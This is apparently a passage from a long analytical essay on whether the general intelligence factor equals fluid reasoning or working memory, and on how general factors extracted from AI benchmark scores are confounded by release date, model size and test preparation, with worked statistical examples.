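Valentin Kvist and Gustafsson (2007), in *The relation between fluid intelligence and the general factor*, trace the claim that g is fluid reasoning to Undheim in 1981 and Gustafsson in 1984. Both thought that Spearman's description of g matched fluid reasoning so well that the two must be the same. The claim also answered an objection from the psychologist John Horn, who regarded g as a mixture of abilities that changed with the test battery. If g is the fluid factor, and researchers can find the same fluid factor in different batteries, g does not depend on a particular set of tests.

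In 1984, Gustafsson found a perfect correlation between the general factor and a narrower ability among 981 people. His tests were good measures of their group factors, but Matzke and colleagues estimated the study's power at 0.60, so it had a 40 per cent chance of failing to distinguish a true correlation of 0.95 from a perfect one. Undheim and Gustafsson repeated the finding in 1987 in groups of fewer than 150 people, with power between 0.14 and 0.48.

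Other researchers did not find an exact match between fluid reasoning and g. When John Carroll reanalysed Gustafsson's data in 1993, the two did not correlate perfectly. He used exploratory factor analysis, in which the analyst does not specify beforehand which tests belong to which factor. Valentin Kvist and Gustafsson suggest that this method failed to find a separate factor for inductive reasoning, which made fluid and spatial ability hard to tell apart. But in 2003 Carroll analysed other data with a model specified in advance, and again found slightly less than an exact match.

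The most powerful analysis used all 42 tests from the Minnesota twin study. In 2005, Johnson and Bouchard found that fluid reasoning had a loading of 1.00 on g, and with so many tests, the power to detect a true loading of 0.95 was 0.99. When they fitted a different hierarchy to the same scores, the fit was better, and g correlated at 0.99 with a perceptual factor based mainly on complex spatial and reasoning tests. Valentin Kvist and Gustafsson think both results support the view that g is nonverbal reasoning. That is plausible because the two factors overlap, but the ability that matched g depended on how the researchers grouped the tests.

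Vocabulary tests can load highly on g even if g is the same as the fluid factor, because a test's loading on g is its loading on its group factor multiplied by that factor's loading on g. If a matrix test loads 0.65 on a fluid factor that loads 1.00 on g, the test loads 0.65 on g. If a vocabulary test loads 0.85 on a verbal factor that loads 0.80 on g, it loads 0.68 on g. Reasoning tests can depend more on skills specific to each test, which lowers the tests' loadings but not the fluid factor's loading on g.

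Vocabulary could reflect g so well because people use fluid reasoning to work out what new words mean. Raymond Cattell's investment theory extends this idea to all knowledge, proposing that people "invest" their fluid reasoning in learning, so those who reason better learn more. Sarraf and colleagues reject the explanation that vocabulary loads strongly on g because g is the same as fluid reasoning, and they describe the evidence for investment theory as weak.

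Valentin Kvist and Gustafsson tested the theory's prediction that fluid reasoning should correlate perfectly with g among people who have had similar opportunities to learn. The correlation should be lower where opportunities are very unequal, because knowledge then depends on opportunity as well as reasoning. They analysed scores on 17 tests from 3,570 people whom Swedish employment offices had tested for vocational training, and grouped them by where they had gone to school.

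| | Everyone | Schooled in Sweden | European immigrants | Non-European immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,570 | 2,358 | 620 | 591 |
| Loading of fluid reasoning on g | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Loading of verbal knowledge on g | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Loading of spatial ability on g | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Loading of processing speed on g | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
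| Increase in chi-square when fluid reasoning is fixed at 1 | 57.76 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The test rejected a loading of 1 for everyone together, but not within any of the three groups. Differences between the groups' average scores help to explain this. The non-European immigrants scored 3.38 standard deviations lower than people schooled in Sweden on verbal knowledge, which the researchers measured mainly with Swedish reading and vocabulary tests. They scored 1.28 lower on spatial ability but only 0.40 lower on fluid reasoning. Combining the groups therefore strengthened the correlation between verbal knowledge and spatial ability, which the loadings imply was 0.24 to 0.33 within the groups but 0.44 for everyone. As in the invented battery, the stronger correlation between the other factors lowered the loading of the reasoning factor.

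The groups were large enough to rule out a loading as low as 0.83, but the immigrant groups were too small to rule out 0.95. By a rough calculation from the combined result, a loading of 0.83 would raise chi-square by about 10 in a group of 600 people, while 0.95 would raise it by only about 1. The sample was also unusual, since 86 per cent were men and nobody took all 17 tests. Valentin Kvist and Gustafsson acknowledge that other predictions of investment theory have had less support. For example, studies that followed people over time have generally not found that earlier fluid reasoning leads to later knowledge in the way the theory implies.

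### Working memory

*Working Memory and Fluid Intelligence*, by Conway, Getz and colleagues, describes complex span tasks, which measure how much a person can hold in mind while doing something else. In counting span, for example, a person counts the blue squares in each of several pictures, then recalls the totals in order.

Kyllonen and Christal (1990), in *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!*, compared working memory with reasoning in four studies of 723, 412, 415 and 594 people. In one of their tasks, a person might have to move the letters H, N and C four places forward in the alphabet to get L, R and G. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* explains that this is difficult because the person has to remember each letter while working on the next. The correlations between working memory and reasoning ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

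Kyllonen and Christal also found that reasoning was more closely related to general knowledge than working memory was, while working memory was more closely related to processing speed. Two factors that correlate at exactly 1 must have the same correlation with any third variable in the same population, so this result is evidence against a perfect correlation.

Others went further and claimed that working memory was identical, or nearly identical, to g. Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, disputed this with a meta-analysis of 86 samples. After correction for unreliability, the average correlation between working memory and g was 0.479, so the two shared only 23 per cent of their variance. Oberauer and three colleagues replied that year that this was a serious underestimate. Conway and colleagues report that Oberauer's group put the correlation between working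 memory and fluid intelligence at 0.85, while Kane, Hambrick and Conway put it at 0.72.

The estimates differ mainly because they treat different things as error, as Spearman's two corrections of the same correlation did in 1904. Suppose that a memory task and a reasoning test each load 0.7 on their own factor, each has a reliability of 0.80, and the two factors correlate at 0.85. The two tests then correlate at 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.42. Correcting this for unreliability gives

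0.42 / √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.52

whereas dividing it by the two loadings gives 0.85 again, because this also removes consistent skill that is specific to one test, such as being quick at counting squares.

In a 2004 study by Colom and colleagues, working memory and g correlated almost perfectly as factors, but Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.32 with a task in which people kept track of changing counts. The higher figure is the relevant one for a claim about factors, but it is a poor guide to how strongly individual tests correlate. The study's three models had about 200 people each and a power of 0.14 to 0.29, so they are weak evidence for a correlation of exactly 1.

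The correlation also depends on how researchers measure working memory. In an early study that Conway and colleagues describe, recalling words while reading sentences aloud correlated at 0.59 with a verbal aptitude test, but recalling a plain list of words correlated at only 0.35. Working memory may also not be a single ability, because factors for verbal and spatial complex span correlated at 0.84 rather than 1 in another study.

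Even the highest of these meta-analytic estimates is well below 1, since a correlation of 0.85 leaves 28 per cent of the variance unshared. If fluid reasoning correlates perfectly with g, then a correlation of 0.85 between fluid reasoning and working memory implies the same correlation between working memory and g. Oberauer and colleagues considered working memory the best available way to explain intelligence, which does not require the two to be the same. Beier's *Working Memory and Intelligence Different Constructs*, the reply from Ackerman's side to both groups of critics, maintained that they are different.

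### Equal ranking and identity

If a very large study with excellent tests found a correlation of exactly 1 between working memory and g, everyone in the population would have the same standing on both. A person 1.3 standard deviations above the mean on one would be 1.3 above the mean on the other, and the two factors would predict any outcome equally well.

Matzke and colleagues imagine a group of children of different ages whose heights and weights correlate at exactly 1. Height and weight would still be different things. If every child then lost two kilograms to an illness, their heights would not change, and the correlation would still be 1, because subtracting the same amount from every weight leaves each weight's distance from the mean unchanged.

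Training could raise everyone's working memory by the same amount without changing g, and the correlation between the two would stay the same. The correlation among untrained people therefore does not show whether training working memory would raise g. To test that, researchers would have to train people's working memory and then measure abilities that the training did not cover.

Injury and changes between generations can also separate abilities that usually go together. Blair (2006), in *How similar are fluid cognition and general intelligence?*, used evidence of both kinds, along with research on child development, to argue that fluid cognition is distinct from general intelligence. In *Difficulties differentiating dissociations* (2006), Kovacs and two colleagues objected that he had confused g with acquired knowledge, and had confused processes that everyone has with differences between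 people. Valentin Kvist and Gustafsson add that many of the studies he reviewed used IQ scores or a first factor as measures of g, and that these can favour acquired knowledge. These are good reasons to question Blair's conclusion, but injury and changes over time still provide evidence about identity that a correlation at one time cannot.

The Swedish results show that whether fluid reasoning matches g can also depend on the population. If they were the same quantity, they would still have matched when the groups were combined. Someone who holds that they are identical can reply that the general factor in the combined sample was a different quantity, produced partly by unequal schooling. But on this view g is whatever is general in a particular population, and fluid reasoning matches it only where people have had similar opportunities.

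A perfect correlation would also not settle which name to keep. Matzke and colleagues argue that if g were identical to a well-defined ability such as working memory, there would be no reason to keep g as a separate cause. A follower of Spearman could reply that the memory tasks had turned out to be excellent tests of g. Both would be describing the same model with one factor fewer, so its fit would give no reason to prefer either description.

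Identifying g with working memory would also require evidence that the memory tasks measure working memory rather than, for example, persistence. Even then, g might not be a single cause. Conway and colleagues think working memory has at least three parts: control of attention, a small set of items held ready for use, and rapid retrieval from long-term memory.

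## General factors extracted from AI benchmark scores

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. As in human studies, the calculation uses only differences within the group, so a strong general factor could appear even if every model scored poorly on every benchmark.

"General intelligence" has two meanings in AI. Computer scientists usually mean roughly human-level ability. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, start from a psychometric meaning. Under this meaning, AI systems show general intelligence if their scores on different tasks correlate positively, however high or low those scores are.

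### The first studies

Kearns credits Burnell and colleagues (2023) with the first factor analysis of language model capabilities. They analysed the scores of 29 models, with between 410 million and 530 billion parameters, on HELM, a standard collection of language tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two, so a general factor above all three was still possible. Comprehension also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. With so few models, the three-factor solution fit poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

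In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near copies, because anyone can take an open model, adjust it slightly and upload the result. The researchers used a clustering program to remove the most similar ones, then dropped models with nearly the same name and the same number of parameters as another. This left 591 models with scores on 12 tests, which covered subjects such as common sense, mathematics, history, law and medicine. The correlations between the tests were all positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73.

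The researchers expected four group factors, borrowed from a theory of human abilities, with a general factor above them, but this model gave two of the group factors negative variances, which are impossible. A single factor also fitted badly. They then settled on a general factor for all 12 tests, one group factor for reading and knowledge, and three extra correlations between particular pairs of tests. In this model the general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in the tests, and its share of the total score (omega hierarchical) was 0.94. The final fit was acceptable, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because the researchers had adjusted the model to the same data.

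The choice of tests also favoured a strong factor. Nine of the 12 came from one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in dozens of school and professional subjects. Three of these nine combined questions on various areas of knowledge and correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were in effect one test included three times.

Human test batteries usually have average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac attribute part of the higher average among AI models to reliability, because a model can answer thousands of questions without tiring. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average fell to 0.63. The two researchers also note that the AI battery had no spatial tests. However, even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler intelligence scales correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

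### "Ability" instead of "intelligence"

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability". They avoided "intelligence" partly because the tests were narrow and partly because of an earlier argument by Gignac and Eva Szodorai, who define intelligence as the capacity to complete *novel* tasks. A language model has read an enormous amount of text before anyone tests it, possibly including questions much like those in the benchmark, so its score may reflect what it has learned rather than how well it handles novel tasks. Gignac and Szodorai call this artificial achievement, and the term "ability" covers both achievement and intelligence.

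The psychologist Douglas Detterman had raised a similar doubt in 2011, after IBM's Watson, which was built to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, beat two of the show's champions. He proposed giving such a machine new IQ tests written by experts. In a harder version, its makers could not add data or algorithms to suit the tests. Ilić and Gignac say modern language models arguably meet the harder standard in part, since developers know they should not train on the benchmarks. They add that the models often fail to apply what they have learned to new cases.

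A strong general factor does not help researchers choose between the names. The English pupils' examination results in 25 subjects also had one, and those results clearly measure achievement. To choose, researchers would need to know what each model had seen in training, or use tasks that no model could have seen. Ilić and Gignac left the question open. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* nevertheless cites them as having chosen achievement, and expands their abbreviation, AGA, as "Artificial General Achievement".

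### "Capability" and "creativity"

The 2026 studies cover newer models and harder benchmarks. The ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* include graduate-level science questions, programming problems and tasks in a computer terminal. A single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models. Its loadings range from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. If there is only one common factor, these loadings determine it almost completely, since any two sets of factor scores consistent with them would correlate at about 0.95 or more. Indeterminacy is therefore a small problem here. It is harder to establish whether "general capability" is the right name for the factor.

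The same paper gave ten models adapted versions of three human tests, including Raven's matrices, which many psychologists rate highly as a measure of g. The models' accuracy on the picture version of the matrices correlated at only 0.09 with their average score on 11 benchmarks, although their combined score on all the adapted tests correlated at 0.86. The low correlation might mean that the models' general factor differs from human g, but with only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68. The models also did worse with images in general, so low scores on the picture version may reflect poor vision instead of poor reasoning.

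In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) extracted a factor from creativity benchmarks and called it creativity. They searched 3,101 papers for these benchmarks and assembled 67 datasets in six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, storytelling, figurative language, and humour. They averaged each of 83 models' scores within each domain, then analysed the six averages. One factor explained 81.5 per cent of the variance. In a smaller comparison on five tasks, creativity was more general across domains in models than in people.

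Two features of the method may have strengthened the factor. Averaging many datasets cancels out much of what is specific to each, so averages tend to correlate more highly with each other than single datasets do. Also, other language models graded the answers for 24 of the benchmarks. Beaty and colleagues used three of these judges and corrected for differences in their leniency, but that correction cannot remove a bias that all three share. If all three gave higher scores to a certain style of prose, a model that wrote in that style would score higher on stories, metaphors and jokes, which is the halo effect that psychologists found in teachers' ratings.

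A creativity factor might also reflect fluid reasoning rather than creativity. Beaty and colleagues acknowledge that many creativity benchmarks plausibly measure reasoning, so they added a separate reasoning test based on letter strings. In an ordinary puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the model has to change "i j k l" in the same way. A model could solve this by remembering similar puzzles. The harder version replaces the alphabet with a shuffled one or a series of symbols, so the model has to work out the rule and apply it to an unfamiliar order.

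Beaty and colleagues report that the creativity factor correlates with reasoning and general knowledge but is separable from both. A correlation below 1 with one reasoning task would not show this, because each task also measures something specific to it and would correlate imperfectly even with a general factor of reasoning. Stronger evidence would be a correlation well below 1 with a general factor from a large battery of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. If the two factors correlated at nearly 1, as the g factors from three human batteries did, "creativity" would describe the tasks in its battery and not a separate attribute.

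They also found in an experiment that telling a model to "be creative" raised its scores far more than switching on its reasoning mode did. This is good evidence that something the instruction brings out raises benchmark scores. But the experiment compares each model with itself, while the factor concerns differences between models. The instruction could help every model equally even if their ranking depended on something else, such as size.

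### Shared ancestors and rising scores

Correlations between benchmarks can be stronger or less certain in a sample of AI models than in a sample of people, partly because many models are adapted from the same originals. If developers made 1,000 models by slightly adjusting 20 originals, and each copy scored much like its original, the results would be hardly more informative than those from 20 independent models. Two unrelated benchmarks can easily correlate at 0.4 by chance among 20 independent models, but hardly ever above 0.1 among 1,000. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which suggests that near copies did not create their factor. Even the 591 were not independent, since different developers had adapted some of the same originals. Models from different companies also learn from overlapping internet text by similar methods.

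Newer models also tend to be better than older ones at almost everything. Suppose that two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with release date and are otherwise unrelated. They would then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A battery of such benchmarks would fit a one-factor model exactly, with every loading at 0.8. The factor would be release date alone, yet it would account for 64 per cent of the variance, close to the 66 per cent that Ilić and Gignac found.

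A researcher can check for this by calculating the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing what each benchmark owes to date:

(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0

If the benchmarks had correlated at 0.82, their partial correlation controlling for date would be 0.18 / 0.36 = 0.50, so they would have something in common besides date.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* corrects for release date. It collects published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half the entries are missing, and only 19 models have scores on all five of its core benchmarks. Release date accounts for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in each of the five. Removing a straight-line time trend lowers the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 per cent. All ten correlations between the core benchmarks stay positive, with an average of 0.71. Among these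 19 models, the general pattern is therefore much more than a by-product of steady improvement over time.

The paper also claims that the general factor grew stronger until early 2024 and then weakened as companies began to build more specialised models. Its title refers to this claim. The table shows the paper's results for four benchmarks.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share of variance |
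|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The first and last rows are almost uninformative because they cover so few models that a large first component can arise by chance. Even if four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would account for about 72 per cent of the variance on average with three models, and about 60 per cent with four. The paper says that four models are too few to confirm the apparent second factor in the last period.

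Chance could account for the whole decline between the two middle periods, which have only seven or eight models each. A correlation of 0.90 among seven models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.99. The paper treats the decline as real, and finds a similar one, from 92 to 77 per cent, when it adds a fifth benchmark. The benchmarks were also getting too easy, which could make the general factor seem to weaken even if the models had not become more specialised. When most models score near the top of a benchmark, its scores vary less and correlate less with others, just as range restriction weakens correlations among employees hired for high test scores.

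The paper also looks for specialisation underneath the general factor. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, it finds that the ten remaining correlations average −0.24 and that seven are negative, and it concludes that models trade one ability against another. However, arithmetic alone would produce about this average. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five remaining values then add up to about zero, and five quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of about −1/4. The pattern among the pairs may still be meaningful, because competition mathematics and graduate science stay positively related, at 0.59, as do school arithmetic and programming, at 0.53, which is what two group factors would produce.

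### Model size as a rival name

Model size, like release date, could be behind a general factor. Ilić and Gignac found that their general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, and that most of the gain came below 10 billion parameters. They regarded size as a predictor of general ability, much as neuron density is in animals. Kearns took the same kind of correlation as a reason to doubt that the general factor deserves its name, and concluded that it is "best explained as a proxy for model scale".

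Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice benchmark on which early language models did poorly. The tasks include recognising sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and working out which shape a piece of code would draw. The rank correlations between tasks averaged 0.64. They ranged from 0.11, between a sports task and a puzzle about liars, to 0.93, between two tasks about recalling the properties of listed objects.

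To remove the effect of size, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to each task:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(log n − β)])

Here n is the number of parameters and c is the score that guessing would give. β is the log size at which a model scores halfway between guessing and perfect, and α sets how steeply scores rise. Size accounted for between 12 per cent of the variance, in the liar puzzle, and 52 per cent, in a task about comic changes to well-known names. Kearns then subtracted each model's expected score and correlated the remainders. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

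About three quarters of the average correlation between tasks remained after Kearns controlled for model size. If the tasks had correlated only because of size, the average would have fallen to about zero, so size explains only part of the correlation.

Kearns next built size into the factor analysis itself, in what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. It has five capabilities, and each depends partly on size:

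capability = (w × log n) + remainder

The weight w differs between capabilities. Each task score then depends on the capabilities through loadings, as in an ordinary factor model, plus an error that belongs to the task. In Kearns's notation the whole model is

B′ = L[w log n] + E

where L contains the loadings and E the errors, including what size does not explain. B′ is the table of scores after a transformation that undoes the S-shaped curve:

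B′ = β + (1/α) × log[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

The transformation stretches differences near a perfect score and near the guessing level, where the raw scores B bunch together. Kearns tried the analysis with and without the transformation, and with and without size. The table gives three of the four versions. Each share is a fraction of the variance that the five factors explain together, and a lower error means a better fit.

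| Version | Largest factor | Second factor | Error of fit (RMSEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out | 72% | 16% | 0.088 |
| Transformed scores, size left out | 41% | 37% | 0.062 |
| Transformed scores, size included | 41% | 36% | 0.068 |

Kearns compares the first row with the last and argues that including size shows the dominant factor to be an illusion. The middle row does not support this, because the dominant factor breaks up once the scores are transformed, before size is included, and adding size then changes almost nothing. The version with size does better on two indices that balance fit against complexity, but this mainly shows that a model's size helps predict its scores.

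The split into five factors also does not rule out a general factor, because Kearns allowed the factors to correlate. Kearns describes the three largest as covering simple listing and parsing, common-sense judgment, and reasoning over many steps. The third appears mostly in the largest models. All three rise with model size, which accounts for 38, 55 and 42 per cent of their variance. This alone would make them correlate at roughly 0.4 to 0.5. A second-order general factor could then be extracted from these correlations, as happened with Thurstone's rotated factors.

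In a separate test, Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, and used them to predict scores on the omitted task. Kearns fitted the prediction equation to the lowest 80 per cent of scores on that task and tested it on the top 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.16 for structured capabilities, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. Both capability estimates predicted much better than size, which is further evidence that the common element is more than size. The difference between structured capabilities and principal components is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one task, about the order of events, accounts for 70 per cent of it.

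### Removing the trend or keeping it

Controlling for release date or model size treats it as a confounder, something that makes benchmarks correlate even though the skills they measure are unrelated. This is right for some questions, such as when a company choosing among models released this month wants to know whether the best one at programming is also likely to be the best at summarising contracts. A correlation that partly reflects the difference between old and new models would make the company too confident that it is.

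But the trend may also reflect real progress. A ten-year-old can do more than a six-year-old in almost every subject, so testing both ages together yields a stronger general factor than testing only ten-year-olds. Spearman corrected for age to compare children with others of the same age, which didn't imply that older children only appear to know more. Similarly, the difference between a 2020 model and a 2025 model may be what "general capability" should mean, in which case correcting for release date would remove most of what we want to measure along with the trend.

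Size raises the same difficulty, because it may be a cause of capability rather than an alternative to it. Ilić and Gignac cite an experiment in which Google researchers built versions of one model, PaLM 2, with between 3.9 and 16.1 billion parameters and gave them 27 tests. Performance improved with size, though not evenly. If larger models do reason better, a factor that rises with size may still measure reasoning, just as a strength test still measures strength even though people with more muscle do better on it. "Model size" is also a poor name for the factor, since size accounted for less than half the variance of the dominant factor that Kearns found in the raw scores.

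The scores are compatible with both readings, but they could also rise together from one release to the next because preparation for the tests improved. Companies know the main benchmarks and train their models to do well on them. Coaching can similarly raise pupils' marks without improving their work in class. To find out how much of the trend is progress, researchers have to compare benchmark scores with performance on tasks that the developers did not prepare for.

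## Outside checks on aggregate AI scores

An outside check on a capability score needs a criterion, and AI models have no teachers whose rankings could serve as one. One way around the problem is to define capability as whatever the benchmarks measure. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined human intelligence this way in 1923: "Intelligence is what the tests test" (quoted in Brock, 2026, *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*). Nobody can refute such a definition, but the resulting score implies nothing about how well a model would do a job or how dangerous it might be.

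The right criterion depends on what the reader of a score wants to know. A company buying a coding assistant could look at how much of the assistant's work its engineers accept. A government worried about losing control of AI would care more about how far a model can speed up AI research. Researchers need to measure the criterion for many models. Its tasks and graders should also differ from those of the benchmarks, because otherwise a high correlation between the criterion and the aggregate score might only mean that the same preparation, or the same grader's taste, raised both.

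### Three ways to build an aggregate

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs every model through the same software and publishes the separate scores beside the index. The company's choice of benchmarks and weights can change the ranking. Suppose one model scores 60 on knowledge and 40 on agentic tasks (those in which a model takes a series of actions by itself), and another scores 45 and 52. With equal weights, the first model leads by 50 to 48.5. If agentic tasks count double, the second leads by 49.7 to 46.7.

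In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead derived the weights from the correlations between benchmarks. They calculated principal components from a table of scores and used a few to predict how models would do on other tasks, including agentic ones. A benchmark gets a large weight in the first component if it correlates highly with the rest, so five near-copies of one coding benchmark would shift the component towards coding. The standard way of calculating principal components also needs a score for every model on every benchmark.

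The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the need for a complete table. It comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They used a form of item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(C − D)])

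Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent.

The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose α is 1 throughout and an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 73 per cent on it, which puts A at 1. Model B scores 88 per cent, which puts B at 2. B also scores 27 per cent on a new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty must be 3. Model Z has taken only the new benchmark and scores 50 per cent, which puts Z at 3, two units above A.

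The comparison between A and Z depends entirely on B and on the assumption that both benchmarks measure the same C. If B were unusually weak at what the new benchmark requires, the method would overestimate the benchmark's difficulty and therefore Z's capability. The published margins of error do not cover this possibility. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of about 152 to 158, but that range is calculated by assuming the one-dimensional scale is correct.

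The units are also set by convention. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

Wilks's theorem about weighted sums suggests that all three methods should rank models similarly, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them measures capability.

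### One factor, but better predictions from several

Zhu tested whether one number is enough to predict how models do on economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work. The data come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, and 421 had scores on enough benchmarks to enter the study. Only 96 had scores on all 12, and the main results come from these.

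Four of the 12 benchmarks are economic. GDPval rates models by pairwise comparisons of their work on professional tasks. In Terminal-Bench v2.1, models complete tasks on the command line. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, they serve simulated customers while following a company's rules.

Zhu first used parallel analysis to look for a separate economic factor. An eigenvalue measures how much variance a principal component accounts for, with one benchmark's variance as the unit. Parallel analysis retains a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds what random numbers would usually produce in a table of the same size. The first eigenvalue, 9.53, was above its limit of 1.79, but the second, 0.91, was below its limit of 1.57. The analysis therefore retained only one factor, with no separate factor for the economic benchmarks.

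Zhu extracted three factors anyway to examine the structure further. The largest accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance that the three explained, and release date explained about half the variance in models' scores on it (R² = 0.505). Removing a linear date trend from every benchmark lowered the largest factor's share to 59.6 per cent. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15 that Zhu had required in advance, a threshold based on a misreading of Kearns's adjustment for model size. The shortfall matters little because the 95 per cent interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points.

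After the date adjustment, all four economic benchmarks loaded at least 0.50 on the same one of the three factors. A test of broad factual knowledge loaded 0.69 on it and a set of hard coding tasks loaded 0.82, so the factor is not specific to economic benchmarks. Zhu describes it as "agentic and work-realistic" and reports the pattern as exploratory because the rule had not supported three factors.

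Zhu's other test, predicting each withheld economic benchmark from the other eleven, gave a different result. Zhu always checked the predictions on models not used to fit them. The table shows the average results for the four economic benchmarks, with errors in standard deviations.

| Information used for the prediction | Typical error | Variance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model scale | 0.741 | 46% |
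| Plain average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| First of the three factors only | 0.950 | 11% |
| All three factors | 0.433 | 81% |
| Three factors and facts about the model | 0.438 | 80% |

Zhu measures the improvement as ΔMSE, the squared error of the plain average minus that of the three factors, or 0.474² − 0.433² = 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055). The error fell clearly on three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for the fourth, τ²-Bench, includes zero.

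The first factor was the largest of the three extracted, but it predicted far worse than a plain average, so calling it a general factor could be misleading. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine this factor's direction, so it may have differed from one group of models to another.

### How both results can be true

A group factor can be too small for parallel analysis to detect but still useful for prediction. Suppose 12 benchmarks all load 0.85 on a general factor, and four of them also load 0.35 on a group factor. The second eigenvalue is then 0.52, below Zhu's limit of 1.57, so parallel analysis would keep only one factor.

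If we withhold one of the four, the plain average of the other eleven benchmarks predicts 76 per cent of its variance. The average weights all eleven equally, although three are closely related to the withheld one. Weighting those three separately from the other eight raises the figure to 81 per cent. These figures are close to Zhu's, although the invented battery has only one small group factor.

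Several factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, with a mean improvement of 0.048, so the extra structure in the real battery is not specifically economic. Zhu's result supports publishing separate scores for all the benchmarks, but it gives no special support for treating economic capability as a separate quantity.

The result also depends on the prediction method. The figures above come from ridge regression, which adds up weighted scores and limits the size of the weights. Zhu also tried random forests and gradient boosting, which sort models into groups using a series of cut-offs. With these tree methods, three factors did worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks, with ΔMSE of −0.23 and −0.18.

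Those losses are much larger than the gain of 0.037, but they are weak evidence against the extra factors, because both tree methods predicted worse than ridge regression even from the average alone, and 96 configurations are few for such flexible methods. However, the analysis plan had not named a method, so the only reason to prefer ridge is its lower error in the same data. Zhu deposited the plan only afterwards, though file records show it existed 59 minutes before the data were downloaded.

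### How far a withheld benchmark is external

The plain average predicted 77 per cent of the variance in the economic benchmarks, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.88. Three factors predicted 88 per cent of the variance in GDPval alone (a correlation of about 0.94). These figures are among the most recent linking general benchmark scores to work-like tasks, and they are much higher than any correlation between intelligence tests and job performance.

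The comparison makes the benchmarks look more predictive than they are. Release date and scale predicted 46 per cent of the variance without any test scores, so part of the agreement reflects the difference between old and new models. The same company also ran all 12 benchmarks with the same software. When Zhu withheld Terminal-Bench v2.1, a harder set of terminal tasks stayed among the predictors, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking each helped predict the other. Withholding all four economic benchmarks together would have been a stricter test, as Zhu acknowledges.

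Benchmarks that simulate work can also misrepresent it. *Measurement Without Validity* describes an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of a set of airline booking tasks. It also reports a study by Seshadri and colleagues that replaced the simulated customers in a retail version of τ-Bench with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. An aggregate score could therefore predict such a benchmark perfectly and still mislead a company about how well an agent would serve its real customers.

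### What 56 benchmarks have in common

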